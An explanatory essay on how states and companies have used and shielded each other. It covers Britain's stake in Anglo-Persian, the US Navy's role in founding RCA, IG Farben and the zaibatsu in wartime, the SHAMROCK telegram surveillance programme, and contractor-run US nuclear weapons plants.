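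On 12 April the head of the British Treasury, Sir Edward Bridges, wrote to the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian. In the letter, printed in Hansard (1977), he left Bradbury's terms unchanged and praised past cooperation, but he asked the company to keep the government in touch with its general policy and to consult it "in good time" about developments likely to affect its position in Persia. The Treasury had held the shares, the veto and two board seats for 37 years, and his request suggests that it no longer thought two directors were enough to keep it informed. The request does not prove that managers had withheld information from ministers.

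Iran evicted the company's managers in June 1951. Britain went to the International Court of Justice and the UN Security Council, and used threats and a blockade to keep Iran from selling the oil abroad. The court ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the judges in effect accepted Iran's argument that the dispute was between Iran and a foreign company, not between two governments. State ownership gave Britain no better standing than it would have had with a private firm.

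In August 1953 a coup that American and British intelligence services had helped organise removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. The following year an international consortium took over Iran's oil operations. The British company, which soon afterwards took the name British Petroleum, received 40 per cent of the consortium, American companies another 40 per cent and other European firms the rest. It also received about £25 million in compensation from Iran, and payment from its new partners for their shares.

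Money is an obvious reason why Britain fought so hard for the company. Between 1912 and 1951 Anglo-Persian exported 338 million tons of Iranian oil and paid Iran £118 million, about seven shillings a ton. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the British government received £224 million over the same period, nearly twice as much as Iran, with £49 million coming from dividends and £175 million from tax. Any increase in Iran's share would have reduced both. But a wholly private company would also have paid the tax, which made up more than three-quarters of the total, so the shares strengthened an interest that Britain would have had without them.

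Bridges also attributed Britain's concern to the company's importance to the British economy and to the sterling area, the group of countries that used the pound for trade and reserves. Here too ownership made little difference, and governments without shares have also intervened for oil companies. The American government, which owned no part of Aramco or its parent companies, also helped to overthrow Mosaddeq, although it had strategic motives of its own.

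The state also did not always do what suited the company. Sheikh Khazal, who ruled the district around the company's refinery, counted on British protection when Reza Khan, Iran's strongman, moved against him in 1924. Britain did not help him, and Reza Khan took control of the main oil region. The 1954 settlement was also a defeat in one respect, because the company had to share oil production in Iran, where it had once been the only producer.

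On this evidence, neither side controlled the other for long. The company ran its business in Iran largely as it liked, including the payments and working conditions that made it hated. The state decided when to send lawyers, ships and spies. Because the state had left daily decisions to the company, it often entered a dispute only after the company had helped cause it, and by then it had to either support the company or lose the oil.

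### The sale of the state's shares

In 1975 the Bank of England took over about a fifth of BP while rescuing Burmah Oil, the firm that had originally backed Anglo-Persian. This raised the British public share to more than two-thirds. A Labour government, short of money, sold 17 per cent of the company in 1977. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative governments sold more from 1979 onwards and offered the last block, about 31.5 per cent, in October 1987, days after share prices crashed around the world.

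A Kuwaiti state fund then bought more than a fifth of BP. Ministers no longer had a share or a veto, so they referred the purchase to the competition authority and in 1988 made Kuwait cut its holding to 9.9 per cent. In 1914 Bradbury had listed a change in the company's status among the few matters on which the state might use its veto, but ministers were able to deal with this one through ordinary law.

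### The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America

The US government never owned shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), although it did more than any investor to create the company. In early 1919 the British Marconi company, whose American subsidiary handled nearly all commercial radio traffic in the United States, wanted exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, a machine that produced continuous radio waves strong enough for reliable telegraphy across the Atlantic. Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 transmitters. When General Electric asked for royalties instead, Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

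Navy officers feared that the sale would give Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, command of radio as well. On 7 and 8 April 1919 Rear Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York. They could not legally order the company to stop, so they appealed to patriotism. In Bullard's account, which RCA's *Why America Leads in Radio* (1924) reprinted, the company's chairman concluded that going ahead would be "a most unpatriotic action". Bullard also told Owen Young, the director who handled the matter, that President Wilson wanted American control of radio. The evidence for Wilson's part is thinner, consisting mostly of his doctor's testimony in 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had died, and Young's still later recollections.

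General Electric had now lost its only likely customer for the alternator, which had cost it more than $1 million. Young went to Washington to ask what to do with the machine, and the officers suggested that General Electric start its own international radio service. Young thought the service would fail without a government charter granting a monopoly. A naval officer helped the company's patent lawyer draft one, and they finished by 30 May. Under the draft, the Navy would urge Congress to give the new corporation an American monopoly of long-distance, low-frequency radio. The two sides would license patents to each other, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings.

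Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, then returned from Europe. He saw great value in the plan and thought he had the authority to sign it, but he hesitated because it appeared to create a monopoly, and he wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress. He had long wanted the government to own radio, though he doubted Congress would agree. Without waiting for him, General Electric's directors bought out the British holding in American Marconi in September and incorporated RCA on 17 October 1919.

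The planners had expected RCA to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers in return for its monopoly. Daniels's caution left RCA without a charter and so without that obligation, but RCA still gained a near-monopoly of transatlantic radio because it held the alternator and Marconi's stations.

### An admiral at the board table

RCA's articles of incorporation required every director and officer to be an American citizen and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock. They also let the government take part in the company's affairs, but only as far as the directors thought advisable. The board invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and Wilson approved Bullard on 14 January 1920. Bullard evidently attended without being a director, since he is not on the list of directors in RCA's staff magazine, *World Wide Wireless*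 (1921).

Howeth writes that Bullard attended 29 of the 32 meetings held between that January and 28 July 1931, but Bullard died in November 1927. The year is probably a misprint for 1921, when Bullard left his communications post. The remark that Howeth quotes beside the figure comes from an article Bullard published in 1923. Thirty-two meetings would also be plausible for a young company's board over eighteen months but very few over more than eleven years. If the year is 1921, the Navy had an attentive observer in the room for only about a year and a half.

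During those months RCA acted against the Navy's wishes in a matter the Navy had started. Several companies held patents on different parts of the three-element vacuum tube, which modern radio depended on, so none of them could lawfully make it without the others' consent. In January 1920 the Navy urged General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to reach an agreement. They did so in July, and Westinghouse joined them a year later. *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), by the FCC, the American communications regulator, describes how the partners divided the market. General Electric would make 60 percent of the radio receivers and Westinghouse 40 percent, and only RCA would sell them. AT&T got the exclusive right to make and sell broadcasting transmitters.

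RCA then refused to sell tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who did not lease or buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. Hooper protested to Young in December 1920 and warned in January 1921 that the Navy might withdraw from its agreements with the company. Young asked for patience. RCA's directors did not relax the rule until April 1922, and they attached restrictions that at least one competitor rejected. RCA also turned down the government's offer to exchange licences for its own stock of more than 140 radio patents.

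Hooper still favoured a monopoly in mid-1921, but that December he told Senator Elihu Root, an American delegate to the Washington disarmament conference, that monopoly was "a very bad thing". The quarrel also showed how little authority the Navy had. Young told the Secretary of the Navy that he did not know which department could speak for the government on radio, since several were trying to and their policies conflicted. The Navy backed a smaller company, Federal Telegraph, as a competitor on the route to China. By September 1922 Federal was short of money and formed a joint company with RCA, in which RCA took 70 per cent.

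The Navy got what it had wanted in 1919, American control of long-distance radio from the United States, and it went on helping RCA abroad. In 1921, Hooper persuaded French officials to deal with the company. But the alternator, which the officers had fought to keep American, soon lost its importance, and their effort led instead to a monopoly in vacuum tubes. RCA built only about a fifth of the alternator capacity it had planned for its showpiece station on Long Island, because cheaper short-wave transmitters using vacuum tubes overtook the alternator within a couple of years, according to White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*.

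### Ending the radio monopoly

When broadcasting boomed in 1922, RCA could not meet the demand for receivers, and it sued manufacturers that made sets without its licence. Congress responded by asking the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, to study the industry. By the time of the commission's report, RCA controlled about 2,000 patents, according to a summary in *Radio Broadcast*. The report described a virtual monopoly, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, and the commission then filed a formal complaint against RCA and its partners.

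The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1930, and the companies settled it in November 1932 with a consent decree that required General Electric and Westinghouse to dispose of their RCA shares. AT&T had already sold its shares by early 1923. The decree ended the ownership links among the partners but hardly weakened RCA, which kept its radio networks and gained the right to manufacture broadcasting transmitters as well as sell them. In 1941 the FCC described RCA as a vast enterprise that spanned communications, manufacturing and entertainment.

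The Navy's early support did not prevent the suit, just as DuPont's war work did not protect it from prosecution. The Navy's support may have delayed action, since officials had asked for the patent agreement, citing the public interest, and twelve years passed between that agreement and the decree. A separate department with the power to sue forced the change, and neither the Navy nor its observer on the board had any part in it.

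### What the two governments gained

By 1951, Britain had received £49 million in dividends on the roughly £5 million it invested in Anglo-Persian. The stake also kept Shell from taking over the company. But the navy's cheap oil came from the supply contract, which Churchill's officials had been ready to sign without buying any shares. Admiral Bullard's seat on RCA's board gave American officials information but no money. The rules on citizenship and foreign voting in RCA's articles protected better against foreign control, because they applied whether or not an admiral attended.

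Neither government used its place on the board to stop Anglo-Persian's treatment of Iran or RCA's refusal to sell tubes, both of which later caused trouble. The Navy could not have stopped RCA, because Bullard could speak at meetings but not block decisions. The Treasury could have vetoed any Anglo-Persian resolution, but a veto is a poor way to make a company act. The government's directors could have blocked the sale of a refinery, for example, but to get Iran a better offer, the Treasury would have had to use its majority to replace the managers, or order the company to make the offer and accept responsibility for the result.

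## Companies in the war economies of Germany and Japan

The British Treasury was reluctant to give orders to Anglo-Persian because it would have had to answer for the results. The governments of Nazi Germany and wartime Japan did not share this reluctance, and they could ruin or imprison a manager who disobeyed. Even a state with that power needs people who know how to run the factories, so it has reason to pay for cooperation as well as threaten. Compulsion also gives managers an excuse afterwards, but how far it excuses them depends on what they did before the orders came and beyond what the orders required.

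IG Farben, Germany's chemical giant, is the best-documented case, because prosecutors captured its papers and put its directors on trial.

### A price guarantee for synthetic petrol

Germany's leading chemical companies, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, merged to form IG Farben in December 1925. According to US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the company's capital was three times that of all the other significant German chemical firms combined. Its staff grew from 93,742 in 1926 to 187,700 in 1942. It sold dyes and aspirin, and it made petrol from coal at its Leuna works, which cost far more than petrol from imported oil.

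Nazi newspapers attacked Farben's petrol programme before Hitler came to power. In 1932 two Farben managers, Heinrich Bütefisch and Heinrich Gattineau, visited Hitler, who assured them of his support. Once in office, his government wanted more domestic fuel and jobs. Carl Krauch, a Farben director, testified that he told a state secretary, Gottfried Feder, that the company's Leuna plant had to stop at 100,000 tons for financial reasons. On 14 December 1933 the economics ministry signed a contract that guaranteed Farben a price and a volume of sales, according to trial papers in the Mazal Library's online collection. The price covered Farben's costs plus a 5 per cent return on capital, and the company owed the state any profit above that. Cross-examined at Nuremberg, Bütefisch agreed that this excess had come to about 91 million reichsmarks.

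Farben signed this contract voluntarily. BASF's *Who we are*, the successor company's own history, describes the fuel business as highly unprofitable and the agreement as a way to secure it. Only three of the 17 regular board members belonged to the Nazi party in 1933, so Farben's motive was probably more financial than ideological. The contract made Farben's fuel business dependent on the state's price, and the state came to depend on synthetic fuel, which met about half of Germany's petroleum needs between 1940 and 1944, according to German History in Documents and Images.

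### Carl Krauch's two employers

In 1936 Hitler launched the Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war and put Hermann Göring in charge. Carl Krauch, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, ran research for Göring's raw materials staff, and in 1938 Göring made him plenipotentiary for chemical production. Krauch kept his seat on Farben's managing board throughout, and in 1940 he became chairman of its supervisory board. He also drafted the state's targets for fuel, rubber and explosives, which his Farben colleagues later said they had been compelled to follow.

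The arrangement could hurt Farben's competitors. *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (Hayes, 2008) describes the case of Johannes Eckell, a former Farben employee who had become the official responsible for the chemical industry. In early 1939 he refused to let Farben's rival Degussa build plants for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, and he did not relent until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to Farben. Eckell's career does not prove that he meant to favour his old employer, and wartime shortages also lengthened the delay.

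The state also acted against Farben, setting up five regional firms to compete with it after the company was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres. Within the company, the chairman, Hermann Schmitz, was losing control of spending. In 1938–39 he tried to cut investment because new plants threatened to exhaust the reserves, but he failed because several division heads cared more about expanding with state support than about the company's finances. Individual divisions had formed their own alliances with ministries and the armed forces, which he could not easily break.

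### How free were firms to refuse?

Historians disagree about how much choice such companies had. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms kept "ample scope" to plan their own production and investment, despite rationing and licences. Their main evidence is the contracts for war-related projects, in which the state usually offered firms a choice of terms that divided the risk in different ways. They also note that Farben declined a request in 1939 to expand its rayon output, and avoided investing much of its own money in a buna (synthetic rubber) plant at Fürstenberg that the regime urgently wanted. They think the regime held back partly because it believed private owners worked more efficiently.

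Peter Hayes, a historian of Farben and Degussa, accepts that the regime preferred inducements but thinks the exceptions frightened other companies. The state forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933 and made companies finance a new fuel firm, Brabag, in 1934. In 1937 it in effect confiscated iron ore fields from the steel industry for a state company, the Hermann-Göring-Werke, and Göring broke the owners' resistance by threatening to charge them with sabotage. Hayes's best evidence is a memorandum of October 1938 recording a meeting of coal and steel executives. Göring had told one of them that if industry did not earn another billion reichsmarks from exports, he would appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors. The executive who wrote the memorandum thought expropriation would be unavoidable if the state found the companies' performance unsatisfactory. Because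 it was written privately in 1938 and not for a legal defense, the memorandum is more credible than similar claims made at Nuremberg.

Hayes also objects that Buchheim and Scherner consider only projects that the state wanted. Companies had their own plans, and officials could block those plans by withholding building materials, machines or labour, as Eckell did with Degussa. Taxes on company profits rose from 20 per cent in 1935 to 55 per cent in 1942, and the state capped dividends. A firm with large reserves and few permitted uses for them would find a state contract attractive even if nobody threatened it.

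Buchheim and Scherner emphasise that firms could decline contracts, and Hayes that firms had to abandon plans, so both can be largely right. A company could often refuse a particular project, but it could not stay out of an economy organised for war. Hayes's case is strongest for large chemical and heavy industrial firms, and he allows that Buchheim and Scherner's account may suit smaller ones. Schanetzky writes in *Big Steel and World War II* that the extent of corporate freedom is still controversial.

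Some of Hayes's evidence on responsibility counts against the companies. He finds that executives mostly worried about losing markets or specialised knowledge to more cooperative rivals, and less about nationalisation. In October 1940 Farben executives argued for joining the regime's aluminium programme in occupied Norway because the Hermann-Göring-Werke might otherwise take the business and reduce Farben's share. The state had deliberately created this pressure, but fear of a competitor is an ordinary business motive and excuses far less than fear of being sent to a concentration camp.

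### Rubber at Auschwitz

In early 1941 Farben chose a site beside Auschwitz, in German-annexed Poland, for a new buna plant. Hayes writes that the company accepted the location because the state insisted on it and Farben's leaders thought refusing would endanger their rubber monopoly. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found no proof that the authorities compelled Farben to choose the site, although they favoured it. It concluded that Farben had weighed many factors, including the availability of camp prisoners for construction work. The two accounts are compatible if officials pressed hard for a plant in the region and Farben agreed for commercial reasons, such as protecting its monopoly.

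IG Farben used prisoners from Auschwitz to build a rubber plant near the camp, though the plant never produced any rubber. The camp's commander preferred to keep the prisoners inside the camp, and the Nuernberg Military Tribunal concluded that they "were not forced upon Farben". In 1942 the company built a separate camp next to the site, at Monowitz, with money from its technical committee, which the director Fritz ter Meer chaired. Farben paid the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, three or four reichsmarks a day for each prisoner. The SS sent many of those too weak to work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. Estimates of the deaths among Farben's prisoners range from about 10,000 to more than 25,000.

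Farben used camp labour early and on a large scale, but by late 1944 nearly half a million camp and ghetto inmates were working for hundreds of firms (Hayes, 1998). Most firms took prisoners later in the war, when officials controlled nearly all labour, so they have a stronger claim to have been compelled than Farben does for its decisions of 1941 and 1942.

### What the judges counted as compulsion

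American prosecutors indicted 24 Farben managers in May 1947, and 23 stood trial because one was too ill. According to Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*, the judges acquitted all 23 of planning aggressive war and cleared the three men accused of SS membership of that charge. They convicted nine men of plundering property in occupied countries and five of crimes involving slave labour. Ter Meer was guilty on both counts, so the judges convicted 13 men in all and acquitted ten of every charge. The sentences ranged from eighteen months to eight years, and the men most directly involved in building the Auschwitz plant received the longest.

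The defendants argued that the state had imposed production quotas and then prescribed the labour to meet them, so they had no choice. The judges largely accepted this. They thought a director who openly refused would have faced "prompt and drastic retaliation", and they adopted the main Nuremberg trial's test of whether a moral choice was in fact possible.

The Farben judges limited the defence of necessity by following the ruling in the trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick. Flick's colleague Bernhard Weiss had sought to build more railway wagons than the government's quota required, and had arranged for Russian prisoners of war to do the work. The court held that Flick and Weiss could not plead necessity, because the initiative came from the company. The Farben judges used the same reasoning to convict Krauch, ter Meer, Otto Ambros, Bütefisch and Walter Dürrfeld, mainly over Auschwitz.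 They accepted the defence for the managers of Farben's other plants, who had taken the forced labourers allocated to them.

Judge Paul Hebert dissented on slave labour. He wrote that Farben's board had cooperated willingly, and that necessity is no defence for people whose will "coincided with the will of those controlling the government" (Mazal Library copy of the dissent). He would have held the whole managing board responsible. In a separate opinion on the war charges, he wrote that Farben had expected rewards for its collaboration.

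The majority's test of initiative is practical because initiative leaves evidence such as letters and budgets, whereas willingness is hard to prove. But the test is lenient toward directors who approved a policy and left others to carry it out. It also treats quotas as imposed on Farben from outside, although Krauch had helped to set the state's chemical targets. Compulsion can reduce a company's responsibility for doing what an order required, but it is a much weaker excuse for what the company volunteered to do or for orders its own people helped to draft.

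The lead prosecutor, Josiah DuBois, wrote that the sentences were "light enough to please a chicken thief". All the convicted men were free by early 1951. Two years later a Frankfurt court awarded 10,000 marks to Norbert Wollheim, a former prisoner at Monowitz, who had sued what remained of Farben. The company appealed, and in 1957 it settled with him and other survivors for 30 million marks.

### Japan's business families and the army

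Each of Japan's *zaibatsu* was a group of companies that a wealthy family controlled through a holding company, a firm whose main business was owning shares in other firms. The largest were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. Mitsubishi designed the navy's Zero fighter and built the battleship *Musashi*. By the end of the war, the four groups held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies, up from about a tenth in 1937.

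The zaibatsu often had bad relations with the military. Many young officers and nationalists blamed the families that owned them for rural poverty, and in March 1932 an extremist murdered Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui's holding company. After conquering Manchuria, the army at first tried to develop it without the old zaibatsu, and in 1937 it brought in Nissan, a newer group. In 1940 officials proposed separating company management from ownership so that managers would serve production targets instead of profits. Business leaders got the plan weakened, and executives from the large firms ran most of the "control associations" that began allocating materials in each industry in 1941.

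A law of October 1943 gave the state more control by letting it designate munitions companies. Each had an executive who answered to the government for output and whom officials could punish. In April 1945 the government took over management of Nakajima, a major aircraft maker outside the four groups. Mitsui and Mitsubishi had more bargaining power than most German firms, and the war made them bigger, but they had not directed Japan's move to war. They also used forced labour, including Chinese and Korean workers in their mines.

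### Dividing IG Farben

American forces took control of Farben's property in their occupation zone on 5 July 1945. On 30 November the four Allied powers, acting as the Control Council, extended the seizure to the whole country. Law No. 9 gave the council legal title to all the company's property. Under the law, a committee of four officers, one from each zone, was to make some plants available for reparations, destroy those useful only for war, disperse the ownership of the rest, end cartel agreements, and control research and production.

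The committee could not agree on a common plan, so each power largely handled its own zone. The Soviet Union removed equipment from the eastern plants, which included Leuna, and ran others as Soviet companies before East Germany took them over. Poland kept the Auschwitz plant. In the western zones, American officials at first wanted dozens of small companies. German managers and trade unions argued that these would be too weak to compete abroad, and the Allies accepted a few large ones instead. A law of August 1950 provided for the final division. Bayer and Hoechst became companies again in December 1951 and BASF in January 1952, alongside a few smaller firms.

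Three of the firms that had merged in 1925 were therefore re-established, roughly one in each western zone. Farben's shareholders received shares in the successor companies. The old company survived as a shell in liquidation. Wollheim sued this shell, which paid the settlement, while the factories kept operating under other names.

### Dividing the zaibatsu

In Japan the American occupiers first set out to end the families' control of the four groups. In November 1945 they approved a plan, originally proposed by Yasuda, to dissolve the groups' holding companies. The Holding Company Liquidation Commission, which started work in 1946, took over shares held by 83 holding companies and 56 family members and sold these to employees and the public. The families received government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of the bonds' value. The occupiers also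 barred family members and many senior executives from their posts.

In 1947 the occupiers went further. A new antimonopoly law banned holding companies, and an order in July dissolved the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi, each of which split into more than a hundred firms. In December Japan's parliament, under American pressure, passed a deconcentration law aimed at individual companies so large that they hindered competition. The commission listed 325 of them in February 1948.

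By then opinion in Washington had turned against the programme. American businessmen and some senators called it socialist, and the occupation was expensive because Japan could not yet pay for its own food. Officials also wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union. An American review board arrived in May 1948 and removed nearly all the firms from the list. The commission split 11 companies, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Japan Steel, ordered seven others to give up plants or shares, and left the large banks alone.

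After the occupation ended in 1952, companies that had belonged to the same group began buying one another's shares and borrowing from the same bank, and their presidents met regularly. Mitsubishi's trading company reunited in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959. The three parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries merged in 1964, and the two main successors of Japan Steel followed in 1970. These new groups, known as *keiretsu*, were looser than the old ones. No family controlled them, and holding companies remained illegal until 1997.

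### Why defeat mattered

Occupation removed the protections a company usually has when a state depends on it. The German and Japanese governments could no longer shield their suppliers on grounds of national security. The occupiers could take property by decree, and they did not initially need what the companies made. By contrast, the US Justice Department took two years to settle its case against RCA and its partners, and the settlement left RCA intact.

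Even with armies in both countries, the occupiers became less willing to break up companies once they needed something from them. American officials cut the list of Japanese companies to be broken up after deciding that they needed a prosperous ally. The Allies completed the division of Farben in a way that German managers could accept, while the Korean War was raising demand for industrial goods.

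The changes in ownership were the most lasting. The Japanese families never regained control of their groups, and BASF, Bayer and Hoechst did not merge again. The factories and technical skills mostly survived, and many of the managers kept or regained senior posts. Carl Wurster, acquitted at Nuremberg, led the new BASF. Friedrich Jaehne, convicted of plunder, became chairman of Hoechst's supervisory board in 1955, and ter Meer took the same post at Bayer in 1956.

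## How public accountability is lost

The Allies could put IG Farben's directors on trial because Germany had lost the war and prosecutors held the company's files. An undefeated state keeps control of its files, and a company that helps it in secret may never have to explain itself. Outsiders took thirty years or more to learn what American telegraph companies, American weapons contractors and a Swiss maker of cipher machines had been doing for governments.

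### A test for accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or minister. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, prison, forced resignation or public disgrace. Accountability requires only that consequences be possible. Politicians tend to use the word more loosely, for good conduct in general, which makes it hard to say when accountability is missing.

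Accountability in this sense requires more than transparency. Publishing information helps a forum do its work, but a company that publishes a report and takes no questions has not answered to anyone. Accountability also differs from legality. A court is one kind of forum, but it judges only whether conduct broke the law, and a lawful operation can still be reckless. Unlawful conduct may also go unjudged if the people it harmed never find out.

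When a company does secret work for a state, each can use the other to avoid scrutiny. Legislators watch an agency through its budget, staff and records, but work that a company does on its own premises may leave little trace in any of these. Customers, workers and regulators would normally question the company, but its managers can reply that the work is official and the details are secret. Bovens describes a related "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. This problem is severe in secret partnerships because the few people who know the whole arrangement eventually retire, and their successors may continue it without knowing who approved it.

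### Copies of the telegrams

During the Second World War, American military censors could read any international telegram. In August 1945, the Army's codebreakers wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' messages, so they sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies. The operation, later codenamed SHAMROCK, lasted until May 1975. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a report by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate.

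ITT refused at first. A vice-president of Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. Three days after the trip began, the Army's men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only holdout, and ITT's president gave in on a similar condition. The president of RCA, the radio company that the Navy had helped to create, was willing but also wanted to hear from the attorney general. The Communications Act of 1934 prohibited anyone who handled a telegram from disclosing its contents, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose them.

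All three companies were handing over messages by 9 October. The committee found no document showing that the attorney general, Tom Clark, had given the ruling the companies wanted. In March 1946 the Army acknowledged in a letter that Western Union and RCA were in "precarious positions" because nobody had established that the work was legal.

In 1947 the companies asked the president, the attorney general and the secretary of defense for assurances that the programme was essential and that the government would not prosecute them. The defense secretary, James Forrestal, gave ITT and RCA these assurances on 16 December, saying that he spoke for President Truman but could not bind his successors. The following June his office tried to get Congress to legalise the arrangement. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and let the chairman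 decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want an open debate, and the amendment went no further. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949, and the Church Committee found no sign that the companies ever asked again.

In seeking these assurances, which also kept the programme secret, the companies were asking the officials responsible for enforcing the law to promise not to enforce it against them. In Bovens's terms, they wanted to remove the possibility of consequences before anyone had questioned them.

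The programme grew well beyond its original purpose. RCA and ITT provided nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union provided only certain foreign messages, in later years mainly those to one country. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took over in 1952, at first received the messages on microfilm and paper tape, in volumes too large to search by content. After RCA switched to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA could search the messages by computer. From 1966 to 1973, the CIA rented office space in Manhattan for the NSA, disguised as a television tape company, where staff copied the tapes. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

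The NSA could also pick out telegrams using "watch lists" of names from the FBI and other agencies. By 1967 these lists included American civil rights and antiwar activists. The NSA distributed about 2,000 reports based on the lists between 1969 and 1973, drawing on all the traffic it collected. The committee found no evidence that foreigners were supporting or controlling the activists to any significant degree.

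In 1945 the companies worried about breaking the law, yet they never asked the NSA whether it was reading their customers' telegrams. The Church Committee (1975) found that they had decided at the outset to keep no documents. The executives who inherited the arrangement assumed that someone had settled its legality. In February 1968 a vice-president of Western Union International discovered a microfilm machine in the company's transmission room, and the president told his staff to find out whose it was. The NSA courier who collected the film said only that he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company kept providing some messages until 1972.

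### Who exposed SHAMROCK

The Church Committee assigned its investigation of the NSA to L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer. According to his *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, the agency had never had to answer to Congress for its conduct. The Senate's armed services and appropriations committees approved its funding, but each had only one staff member cleared to know about the agency, and neither had heard of any problem. Snider's first lead was a list of the CIA's past abuses, compiled by CIA employees for their director, which mentioned the New York office. NSA officials put off his questions for weeks and agreed to a full briefing only after newspapers had printed part of the story.

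Snider advised the committee not to name the companies. He argued that they had acted out of patriotism and without payment, and that exposing them would bring lawsuits and make other firms reluctant to help. The chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. President Ford's attorney general asked the committee in person not to publish. The committee voted to publish anyway, and Church read out the report, with the companies' names, on 6 November 1975, thirty years after the programme began.

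The Army's letters about the companies' legal fears were not part of that debate. The government found them in March 1976, and nine more documents turned up in April. These records strengthen Schwarz's argument because they show that the executives knew they might be breaking the law and went ahead against their lawyers' advice. Snider found it "highly suspicious" that the files appeared months after his investigation ended.

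A House subcommittee chaired by Bella Abzug met more resistance. In February 1976 it voted 6 to 1 to recommend contempt citations for four current or former FBI agents and an NSA employee who had refused to testify, according to its press release, *Abzug Panel Recommends Contempt Citation for FBI and NSA Employees* (1976). RCA and Western Union executives appeared the following week (*Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications*, 1976). Customers sued the companies, but the Justice Department prosecuted nobody. Congress had finally been able to question the agency and the companies and judge them in public, but the consequences were mostly embarrassment.

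### The 1978 law and the 2008 immunity

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Agencies that wanted to tap communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence now generally needed an order from a special court that sits in secret. A company could lawfully help if it had such an order, or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other officials that the law did not require one. People could sue for damages if the government spied on them unlawfully. Both houses of Congress had created permanent intelligence committees, which could question the agencies afterwards.

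Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, wrote 23 years after the investigation that the reforms had lasted. He said lawyers were more involved, responsible officials signed written agreements, and the NSA was careful with Americans' messages. Soon afterwards, in October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's orders, and telephone companies helped.

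The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers brought about 40 lawsuits against the companies. In April 2008 lawyers in the combined cases filed pages from the Church Committee's report as an exhibit. That July Congress required judges to dismiss any such suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the programme and officials had determined it was lawful. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

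Supporters of immunity argued, much as Snider had in 1975, that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack and that the officials who had asked for help should answer for the programme. This argument depends on the officials having to answer in court, but most suits against the government failed too, often because judges would not allow secret evidence or found that the plaintiffs could not prove the NSA had spied on them. The last large suit ended in 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

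The 1978 reforms therefore worked only in part. The public learned of the programme after four years instead of thirty, but through a leak rather than any procedure in the law. The reforms had led companies to insist on written requests, but these letters protected the companies better than their customers, because they qualified the companies for immunity. One letter relied on the White House counsel's view that the programme was lawful, at a time when the Justice Department would not vouch for it.

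### Weapons plants run by contractors

The US government owned most of the factories that made its nuclear weapons, but private companies hired the workers and ran the plants. Officials call this "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government paid a company's costs plus a fee and covered claims arising from the work, as it did at Hanford.

That protection gave the contractors less reason to prevent harm, because they could pass most of the bill to taxpayers. Outside regulators had little authority over the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, until Congress abolished it in 1974, and later the Energy Department set safety rules for the plants while pressing them to produce more.

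Secrecy protected the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors from claims as well as from spies. In October 1947 officials at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee recommended rewording or deleting passages in scientific papers that might encourage claims against the commission or its contractors. A presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments made this public in 1995.

People living near nuclear weapons plants often learned of the dangers years or decades late. In December 1949 Hanford, then run by General Electric, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a test related to detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned of it only in 1986, after local campaigners and reporters pressed the Energy Department into releasing thousands of pages of records. At Fernald in Ohio, where a subsidiary of the National Lead company had processed uranium since the early 1950s, officials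 knew by 1981 that uranium had reached nearby wells, but the families using them did not find out until 1984. Residents sued the contractor, and in 1989 its customer, the Energy Department, settled the case for $78 million.

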